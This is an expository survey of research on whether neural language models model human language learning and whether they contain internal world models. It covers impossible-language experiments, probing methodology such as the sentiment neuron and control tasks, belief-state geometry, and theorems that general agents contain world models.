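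These experiments use artificial sentences. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) compares networks with children on constructions that linguists have used to argue for innate knowledge of grammar. With about 10 million words of training, transformers did better than chance on several of them, even without direct examples. One was binding, the rules for what words such as "herself" can refer to. The networks beat chance on binding, as four-year-olds do, but levelled off at about 75% even with 100 million words, while children reach 90% by the age of six. The networks are therefore decent evidence against the strongest claims about what children can't learn from the language they hear, but they are not yet good models of the children.

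### Impossible languages

Many linguists think that the rules of human grammar refer to phrases and never to counted positions, so no language could mark a verb by putting its ending exactly four words later. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If they are right, networks lack a bias that limits which languages people can learn.

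Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by scrambling English in various ways and training small GPT-2 networks on the results, with five random starts for each language. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English was the easiest to learn. The hardest version shuffled each sentence at random, and the next hardest used one fixed shuffle for all sentences of the same length.

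Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that these two results prove little. Random shuffling leaves no word order to learn, and the fixed shuffles require a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, which any learner would find hard. They stress that GPT-2 learned several of the other languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every impossible version was harder than English. Both statements can be true, and the disagreement is partly about whether a very small gap counts.

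Later studies weakened the case for a human-like bias. Ziv, Lan and Chemla's *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied six kinds of scrambling to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder, but reversing whole sentences made only two harder. *Anything Goes?* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) was more favourable to such a bias, finding that networks tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic still had higher perplexity than a locally shuffled English, so perplexity alone doesn't separate real languages from impossible ones.

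Scrambling the word order of English training text increases perplexity less in larger networks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained networks of several sizes on scrambled English and on matching versions with normal word order. The table shows how much the scrambling increased perplexity.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
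|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large networks rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form. But the Llama and Qwen networks had trained on trillions of tokens before they saw scrambled text, so they may only have had to learn to unscramble English. This is more like an adult learning a code than a child learning a first language. Comparing the Qwen networks with each other is fairer, since all had 18 trillion tokens of earlier training. Going from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights reduced the gap for the fixed shuffle from 21.8% to 17.0%, and for the late verb marker from 2.2% to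 1.2%. Size seems to narrow the gap, but by much less than a comparison with GPT-2 suggests.

The human evidence is mixed too. Futrell and Mahowald point out that adults in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment because brain scans showed that the impossible rules didn't engage a network around Broca's area in the usual way. Ease of learning is an odd test to set for machines if it doesn't separate the two kinds of language in adults.

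Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, prefer to use these experiments to find out which biases matter. For example, a transformer has in effect a perfect memory for the words in its input, so researchers could restrict that memory and see whether the model then learns more like people do. This seems a better use of the method than asking whether networks pass or fail. The results so far suggest that small transformers are biased towards languages that keep related words close together, as human languages do. There is little evidence that they are also biased against rules that depend on counting words, which human languages supposedly don't allow.

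### One speaker or a theory of learning

A trained network has fixed weights and gives every sentence a definite probability. In this respect it resembles the grammar of one adult speaker. The computational linguist Marco Baroni has proposed treating networks as algorithmic linguistic theories that predict which sentences speakers will accept. Linguists can check these predictions against speakers' judgments, as they would with a grammar written as rules.

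One set of trained weights is at most a theory of the language it was trained on. The same architecture trained on Finnish would give at most a theory of Finnish. A theory of how people learn languages would have to include the architecture, the learning rule and the data, since together these determine what kind of grammar the network learns. Universal Grammar, the innate endowment Chomsky proposed, belongs to this second kind of theory because it is supposed to explain how a child could learn any human language.

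Even these three don't fully determine the result. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in a random order, and both can affect which rule the network learns. Ahuja and colleagues trained five networks for each experiment. With language modelling, some networks got 100% of the new sentences right in every task, while others of the same design, trained on the same examples, got fewer. The 75% average for English questions therefore combines networks that scored differently.

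McCoy, Min and Linzen found a larger spread in their 2020 paper "BERTs of a feather do not generalize together". They trained 100 copies of one pre-trained network, BERT, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. All the copies started with the same pre-trained weights, so this spread came only from the last stage of training.

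The number of networks a researcher needs to train depends on the claim. One successful network is enough to refute a claim that no learner could acquire a rule, but one failure shows much less. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' variants, three of the five networks learned the hierarchical rule perfectly. If the true rate were 60%, a researcher who trained only one network would have a 40% chance of getting one that didn't, and might conclude that the design can't learn the rule.

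Some of the work on impossible languages relies on a single training run per condition. Kallini and colleagues trained five networks per language and Yang and colleagues three, but Ziv and colleagues seem to have trained only one per dataset, since their design needs 81 datasets and they report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per run. Many of their learning curves almost coincide, so a different random start might have reversed some of the 54 comparisons. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also used one run per condition and found a final loss of 0.83 for English and 1.81 for reversed English. Reversal therefore made perplexity about 2.7 times as high, whereas full reversal raised it by only 1.1% in Jia and colleagues' GPT-2. The difference between these results probably comes from data and set-up as well as chance, but one run per condition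 is not enough to tell how much is chance.

Variation between networks of the same design is also a problem if the design is meant as a theory of how children learn. Children seem to settle on the right generalisations quickly and uniformly even though each hears different sentences, whereas networks of one design can learn different rules from exactly the same sentences. A linguist could reasonably use one of Ahuja and colleagues' perfectly scoring networks as a model of how an adult forms questions, and still reject its design as an account of how the adult learned to form them.

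## What would count as a model inside a network?

A network can be a poor model of a speaker and still contain good models of other things. To find out whether it does, researchers need a definition that limits how they may match activations to a target. Li and colleagues propose a testable one, which starts from a basic definition of containing a model and adds conditions that rule out trivial ways of meeting it.

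### The basic definition

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the real living room. The network receives only camera images of the room, so an observation function α turns each state of the world into an input in X. The network f then turns that input into an output in Y, which is a command to the motors.

Li and colleagues divide the network into two parts. The first, f₁, turns the input into intermediate activations Z, and the second, f₂, turns Z into the output. In a transformer, Z could be the vectors at every position after a given layer, because the input can affect later layers only through them.

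The candidate model M is a simplified picture of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Two functions lead to it. A modelling function φ₁ goes there directly from the world, as a person would by looking round the room and marking the plan. A readout g, which most researchers call a probe, goes there from the activations. The network contains the model if both routes end at the same point:

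φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

If we photograph any arrangement of the room, run the first part of the network on the photograph and apply the readout, the result should match the mark that the person made.

Both φ₁ and g have to be simple. Otherwise researchers could pick any readout and define M as its output. A complicated readout might also compute M itself rather than find it in the network. The usual choice for g is a linear function, which takes weighted sums of the activations, and a stricter choice is the value of a single unit. Restricting φ₁ is harder because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues fall back on functions that people can understand and apply, such as the judgments of human labellers, and admit that this is vague.

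The two routes need to agree only approximately, so the score has to be compared with a baseline. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes a probe that reads the contents of beakers from a network's activations after instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. The probe gets about 75% of the beakers right. Guessing that no beaker ever changes gets 63% right, so the probe improves on that baseline by about 12 points.

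### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues' main example of a real network comes from OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The network was trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was an LSTM, an older design that reads one character at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, here stored as the values of 4,096 units. The network was trained without labels for which reviews were favourable, but one unit still came to have high values after favourable text and low values after unfavourable text.

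| Symbol | Meaning | Vacuum cleaner | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | World | Living room | Reviewers and their opinions |
| α | Observation function | Camera | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | Input | Images | Text of a review |
| Z | Middle activations | Activations in a middle layer | Values of the 4,096 units |
| M | Simplified picture | Position on a floor plan | How favourable the opinion is |
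| φ₁ | Modelling function | A person marking the plan | A person labelling the review |
| g | Readout | A simple function of Z | The value of one unit |
| Y | Output | Motor commands | Probabilities for the next character |

Radford and colleagues ran the network on film reviews from IMDB and called a review favourable if the unit's final value was above a threshold. These classifications matched the true labels 92.30% of the time. A classifier that used all 4,096 units scored 92.88%, so the unit meets the basic definition to a good approximation.

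The target is less clearly the writer's overall opinion. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) shows the value changing as the network reads, with big jumps at words such as "best" and "horrendous". Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, added the word "Wonderful" to the end of short film reviews. This reduced the accuracy of a classifier using all the final values from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding ten words had a similar effect on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer. So the final values seem to track the tone of recent text, which usually agrees with the writer's opinion. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as an estimate of "local sentiment", which is a better description of M than the writer's state of mind.

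### What the input already contains

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's input included its exact coordinates. Reading its position from the activations would then show only that the first part of the network hadn't thrown the coordinates away. To exclude such cases, Li and colleagues say that a model is *learned* only if no equally simple function h reads it straight from the input, that is, if no such h satisfies

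h(x) = g(f₁(x))

The sentiment neuron passes the test. Its readout uses one unit, so an equally simple function of the review would use one character, and no single character is enough to tell whether a review is favourable.

This is a rather easy test, though. Radford and colleagues also report that an older classifier, which uses counts of words and short word sequences, scores 91.87% on the same IMDB reviews, less than half a point below the neuron. The network has still done something useful, because the classifier had to learn weights for a great many sequences from labelled examples, while the neuron needs only a threshold. But whether a model counts as learned depends on how researchers write down the input and which functions they treat as equally simple. Li and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest checking whether the readout still works when the first part of the network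 is replaced with a random function.

They also give two warnings about data that contains more than it seems to. The first is that a table of how often words occur near each other already holds a rough map, because texts that mention one Australian town often mention others. Researchers who find geography in a network's activations may have found little more than the information in this table.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such tables explain. He trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of two language models, then did the same with static vectors, which are lists of numbers computed once from word co-occurrence, with no network processing the place name. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe's predictions account for.

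| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector of the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Static vectors for the right Wikipedia article match Pythia on R², although Pythia's typical error is half as large. Much of what the probes recover is which country a place is in. Placing every town at the average position of its country would give an R² of about 0.96. Llama-2 clearly does better than the static vectors, so it has something more, but an R² of 0.8 alone wouldn't have shown this. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every source, including Llama-2, did worse on the missing continents than guessing one average position.

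Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why counts produce maps. They start from a score for how strongly two words i and j are associated:

score(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is how often the words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs at all. The score is zero if the words meet only as often as chance predicts. Suppose that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the word vectors that best reproduce such a table are made of sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves goes round once a year, which gives month number t the coordinates

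( cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12) )

up to a constant. These are twelve points on a circle, in calendar order. For places the strongest waves vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can turn them into approximate coordinates.

Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models. The circle of months survived even when they removed every count of two months occurring together, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season. A large network may use more than these counts, but finding a circle or a map in it is weak evidence that it does.

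"Learned" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The prompt "Marseille" contains no map, so the network had to extract one from its training text. The question is whether that took more than counting how often pairs of words occur together.

The second warning concerns series of measurements. Imagine a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, but a network receives only the position x at regular intervals. If a probe then reads the velocity v from the activations, the network seems to have discovered a hidden quantity. Yet the last two positions already give it:

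v(t) = ω × ( x(t) cos ω − x(t−1) ) / sin ω

where ω is the angle that the oscillation advances at each step. This is a linear function of the input, so the velocity doesn't count as learned.

In 1981, Floris Takens published a proof of a much more general result. If n numbers describe the state of a smooth deterministic system, a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity is generally enough to determine the whole state. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the formal version, in which each state corresponds to exactly one window for most ways of measuring the system. A system with many parts may need only a short window, because the length needed depends on the dimension d of the region the system actually moves in. *Modeling Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos* (2024) puts the requirement at 2d + 1 measurements.

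A network that only kept its last few inputs could therefore appear to contain the entire system. But Takens's theorem doesn't guarantee that the state is a *linear* function of the window, as it is for the spring. If a linear probe can recover the state from the activations but not from the raw measurements, the first part of the network has done some of the computation needed to recover it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to text, which isn't a smooth deterministic system, but a similar question comes up with board games, where the list of moves determines the position.

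### What the probe can learn by itself

Even with a simple probe, high accuracy may come from the probe's own training. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, first trained a probe to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags such as singular noun. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

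| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the small neural network does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

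*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using random tags. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike a real linguistic one. The objection is fair, so selectivity isn't a precise measure of what a network has learned. But a probe that can memorise thousands of random tags is still unreliable. Memorisation isn't a concern for the sentiment neuron, because a single threshold can memorise almost nothing.

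### What the output requires

A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable must have something like sentiment in its later layers, because its output is sentiment. Finding it there would be no surprise. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *emergent* only if no equally simple function h reads it from the output, that is, if no such h satisfies

h(f₂(z)) = g(z)

Li and colleagues do not use "emergent" in its common sense, which describes abilities that appear suddenly during training. The sentiment neuron meets their condition because the network outputs only probabilities for the next character, and the probability of a "t" indicates almost nothing about the reviewer's opinion.

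For a chatbot, whether a probe's result is evidence of a model can depend on the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in a review and then asks whether it is favourable. Just before the reply, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" already reflect the sentiment, so a probe at that point might be detecting the answer the chatbot is about to give. A probe applied halfway through the review, before any question, would give much better evidence.

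### Changing the model to see whether it matters

The conditions so far concern whether a network contains a model, not whether it uses the model. Li and colleagues show how a network could do the first without the second. For example, the middle activations could consist of two blocks, with a perfect floor plan in the first, while the second part of the network reads only the other block. A probe would find the plan, but the plan would not affect the network's output.

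The strongest kind of use is *causally complete*, which means that the picture alone fixes the output:

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

for some function φ₂. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT. Their ordinary *causal* condition asks for less. Researchers choose one aspect of the output, write h for the function that measures it, and require that the picture fix that aspect:

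h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect has to vary from one input to another, or the condition would be empty.

This equation could hold by coincidence on normal inputs. In the two-block example, the second block might contain its own copy of the robot's position, and then the plan in the first would predict the robot's movements without affecting them. So researchers have to change the activations directly and check that the output changes as the model predicts. Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input would produce.

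Radford and colleagues held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of these reviews also contained praise. They suggest that the praise may reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They print five samples of each kind and give no success rate, so the experiment shows that the neuron affects the tone but not how reliably.

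Donnelly and Roegiest are more sceptical about the neuron's importance. When they removed it from the inputs of a sentiment classifier, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. A random set of 100 units usually did better than the neuron alone. These results count against OpenAI's statement that the neuron holds almost all of the sentiment signal. But Donnelly and Roegiest changed only a separate classifier, not the language model, so their results don't show that the neuron has no effect on the text the model generates. Li and colleagues are therefore right that their example still holds.

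Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because several layers of a transformer may hold copies of the same information, and later layers can restore what a researcher changed in one of them. Researchers who edited the board state represented inside a network trained on Othello moves got a stronger effect by changing several layers.

A model may also work only for some inputs. Li and colleagues call such a model *local*, and its equations have to hold only for a restricted set of world states. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose network. The sentiment neuron is probably local. Using all its units, the network scored higher than every other method that Radford and colleagues list on two sets of film and product reviews. But when tested on whether phrases express positive or negative opinions, it scored below three of the six other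 methods listed. OpenAI also reports that the network performs worse the less its input resembles a review.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

A model that meets all these conditions may still be quite limited. Li and colleagues consider only states of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. In a 2024 blog post, Andreas arranged models by the questions people can use them to answer. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains his scale using models of the solar system, such as an orrery, a mechanical model with planets that move round a central Sun.

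| Kind of model | A question it can answer | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question with a stored answer | Any other question |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury be relative to the Earth tomorrow? |
| Orrery | Where will Mercury be relative to the Earth tomorrow? | How would the Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? |
| Simulator | How would the Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Anything that depends on forces it leaves out |

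The criteria of Li and colleagues describe a map. An orrery also needs a rule T that carries the picture forward in time, so that

φ₁(the world tomorrow) = T( φ₁(the world today) )

The sentiment neuron is a map with a single dimension. Its value changes only in response to new text, and nobody has shown that it can predict the sentiment of text the network hasn't read yet. Similarly, a network that keeps track of a changing situation may only be updating its record after each sentence, without working out what will happen next. A simulator needs a rule with parts that correspond to masses and forces, so that it can change one part and run the simulation with the others unchanged.

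Mitchell points out that all of these are tools for a user, and asks what could be the user inside a brain or a machine. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the user is the second part of the network. How much that part has to do also matters, because a network that answers questions well might have a poor model and a very capable second part. Similarly, a good astronomer with a map of the solar system can answer many questions that can't be answered from the map alone.

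In reinforcement learning, a world model includes the agent's choices. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes them as covering both how the world evolves and how actions influence what happens. The rule becomes T(m, a), which takes the present state m and an action a and gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. With such a rule, the vacuum cleaner could compare turning left with turning right before it moved. An orrery can't compare actions because it has only one possible future.

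Engineers usually build these models on purpose, either as a separate component or as an entire network trained to predict the next state, so they know where the model is. Such a network is a model of its environment, but Li and colleagues note that it may not contain a world model in their sense, since it could predict each next state without a simple representation that anyone can read out.

In a third sense, a model represents what causes what in the world. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) argues that a useful world model should capture the properties of things and how those things interact with each other and their environment. Its definition draws on structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes. To predict the effect of an intervention, one replaces the equation for the altered variable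 and keeps the others.

This sense of "causal" differs from Li and colleagues'. Suppose a network predicts storms, and editing its internal value for the barometer reading changes the forecast. That value is causal in Li and colleagues' sense because the network uses it. But if the network also predicts a storm when somebody pushes the needle down by hand, it wrongly treats the reading as a cause of storms. Testing whether the network has learned what causes storms requires questions about interventions in the world, such as moving the needle, because editing its activations only shows what causes its answers.

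### A checklist for the evidence

The first five questions below concern whether a network contains a model, the sixth whether it uses one, and the last two how much the model covers.

1. What exactly is the target, and could the result fit a humbler one, such as recent tone in place of overall opinion?
2. How simple is the probe, and how well does it do on random labels?
3. How much better is it than a crude guess, such as assuming that nothing changes?
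4. Could an equally simple probe read the same thing from the input, or from word counts?
5. Does the output already contain it?
6. Did anyone change the representation, and did the answer change in the way the model predicts?
7. For which inputs does all this hold, and how much of the network's behaviour does it leave to other shortcuts?
8. Does the model cover only states, or also change over time, the effects of actions and causes in the world?

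## Does good prediction require an internal model?

Most of these checks require access to a network's activations. They would matter less if someone proved that any system that predicts or acts well enough must contain a model of what it predicts or controls, because good performance alone would then be evidence of a model. Several theorems come close to this, but they differ a lot in what they assume and in how much of a model they guarantee.

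### Lookup tables

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that seems intelligent because it has a huge table with a suitable reply to every possible input. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the view that language models approximate Blockhead. The tic-tac-toe table that Li and colleagues describe works like Blockhead on a small scale. It never makes a mistake, and it needs only about 550,000 rows, one for each sequence of moves that can occur in a game, so it would fit on a phone.

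So perfect prediction doesn't logically require a model, unless a table counts as one. The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table for language. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ weights. Its training data couldn't fill the table either, since 15 trillion tokens can contain only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

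This is a good reply to Blockhead, but it leaves open many other ways to predict without a model. A network could memorise common passages and use rough rules for everything else. Beckmann and Queloz cite research suggesting that language models memorise some of their training text word for word and learn the statistics of short sequences.

Training can also replace memorised answers with something more general. In grokking, a network first seems only to memorise its training examples and then, much later, starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens. Still, a compact method isn't necessarily a model of whatever produced the data. For example, the compact rule that high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day works fairly well but contains nothing about the Moon.

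### Keeping track of hidden states

When data depends on something hidden, we can say more exactly what the best possible prediction requires. Suppose a printer is either working or faulty. It smudges 10% of its pages when working and 70% when faulty, and after each page it has a 10% chance of switching to the other state. Someone who sees only the pages has to predict whether the next one will be smudged. This is a simple hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects what we observe.

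Let b be the probability that the printer is faulty when it starts the next page. The chance of a smudge is then

P(smudge) = 0.1 × (1 − b) + 0.7 × b = 0.1 + 0.6b

Each page is evidence about the state, and Bayes' rule turns b into an updated probability u:

u = 0.7b / (0.1 + 0.6b) after a smudged page

u = 0.3b / (0.9 − 0.6b) after a clean page

The printer may then switch, so the new value of b is 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), or 0.1 + 0.8u. If b starts at 0.5 and the first page is smudged, u is 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 and the new b is 0.8.

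| Pages so far | Probability of a fault (b) | Probability that the next page is smudged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Smudged | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Smudged, smudged | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Clean, smudged | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Smudged, clean | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Clean, clean | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Researchers call b a belief state. With more hidden states, it is a list of probabilities, one for each state. The belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. "Clean, smudged" and "smudged, clean" each contain one smudged page, but they lead to different belief states, so a predictor that only counts smudges can't be optimal. Some researchers describe in-context learning as the same kind of updating, with an unknown task in place of the printer's state.

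Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for belief states in a small transformer trained on strings from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for Mess3's strings form a fractal. The researchers found a linear projection of the network's final activations that closely resembled this fractal, and the match was closer when the loss was lower. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry occurs in recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM with the sentiment neuron. It interprets attention as moving information around the triangle to build the pattern.

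This is good evidence that small networks trained on such processes contain belief states, but it's less clear that they have to. In the printer example, b equals (P(smudge) − 0.1)/0.6, so it can be calculated from any correct prediction, even one from a table. The example therefore fails Li and colleagues' condition that the output shouldn't already contain the model. The same seems to be true of Mess3, which has as many symbols as states.

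Belief states also contain information about later tokens that doesn't affect the next one. *Constrained belief updates* credits Shai and colleagues with showing that a transformer that minimises its loss must represent the probabilities of the whole future. This claim seems too strong. Suppose a string records two coin tosses and then whether they matched. After the first toss, the second is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the first was. A recurrent network has to store the first toss in its running summary. A transformer can look back at it when predicting the third token, so it doesn't have to work out the consequences any earlier.

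Even a perfect predictor needs only the distinctions that affect what it predicts. If the printer had two kinds of fault that caused smudges equally often and lasted equally long, nobody could tell which one had occurred by looking at the pages, and tracking them separately would not improve predictions. Similarly, a predictor of text may need a good model of what people will write next, but not a full model of why they write it.

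### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" makes a similar argument about control. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. The paper's theorem shows, roughly, that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

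That is a very loose use of the word "model". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping could give the same response to every state. A bolt keeps a door shut whoever pushes it, but it isn't a model of the people outside. Minimising entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a heater that keeps a room at exactly 40°C meets it perfectly even though the room is too hot.

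The premises rarely hold for neural networks. A trained network is only approximately optimal, is usually far larger than it needs to be, and often receives only part of the relevant information. Li and colleagues judge the premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Even if they did hold, knowing that a network responds to each state in a fixed way would do little to show whether it can predict anything.

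### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the exact state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

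A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

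|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most about 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Raising δ to 50% increases the limit at depth 101 only to 0.092.

The method works by offering the agent a choice of bets. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts. It can meet its goal either by first pressing a left button and then having the door open at most k times in ten attempts, or by first pressing a right button and then having the door open more than k times. The first button it presses shows which outcome it is betting on. The researcher repeats the test with different values of k.

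| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

An optimal robot switches to the left button at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 3/10. A robot with a 40% failure rate might switch at k = 2, since 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617, and the estimate would then be 0.2. More attempts give a finer scale and a better estimate, so the error falls as the goals get deeper.

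Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to reach a desired state on its next move can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore seems to work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, at least in small environments.

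This proof relies mainly on its choice of goals. To achieve them, an agent has to choose well between bets on how often a transition will happen, and a researcher who sees enough of those choices can work out the transition's probability. The result matters because the agent's designers don't have to give it a model or train it to report probabilities. But it supports weaker conclusions about agents whose goals don't depend on such fine differences in probability. It also doesn't apply directly to a language model trained on text, which has no such set of goals and usually can't return to an earlier state of the world to try again.

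### Weaker assumptions

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 tries to relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Beyond that limit, an agent's choices might reveal nothing, because an agent that tosses a coin between two halves of a goal always gets at least half the best chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row.

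The extension to agents that can't see the whole state is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and because there is no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that it only has to understand the arithmetic that makes one bet better than the other. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

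In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) treats hidden states more naturally, by asking which future observations an agent must be able to predict. An agent needs to do well only on average across a set of bets. Even then, if two histories call for confident, opposite bets, an agent that stores both histories as the same memory must lose on at least one of those bets. The set must be varied enough, or an agent that always gives the same answer might do well.

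Even perfect betting may reveal very little about an agent's internal model. In the printer example, the best even-money bet after two pages is that the next page will be like the last one. An agent that only makes such bets can treat "smudged, smudged" and "clean, smudged" alike, although the chance of another smudge is 62% in the first case and 52% in the second. Nayebi proves that the probabilities can be recovered if the agent also has to compare each event with lotteries of different known odds. Cross-entropy loss has a similar effect, because minimizing it requires giving each token the right probability, not just picking the most likely one.

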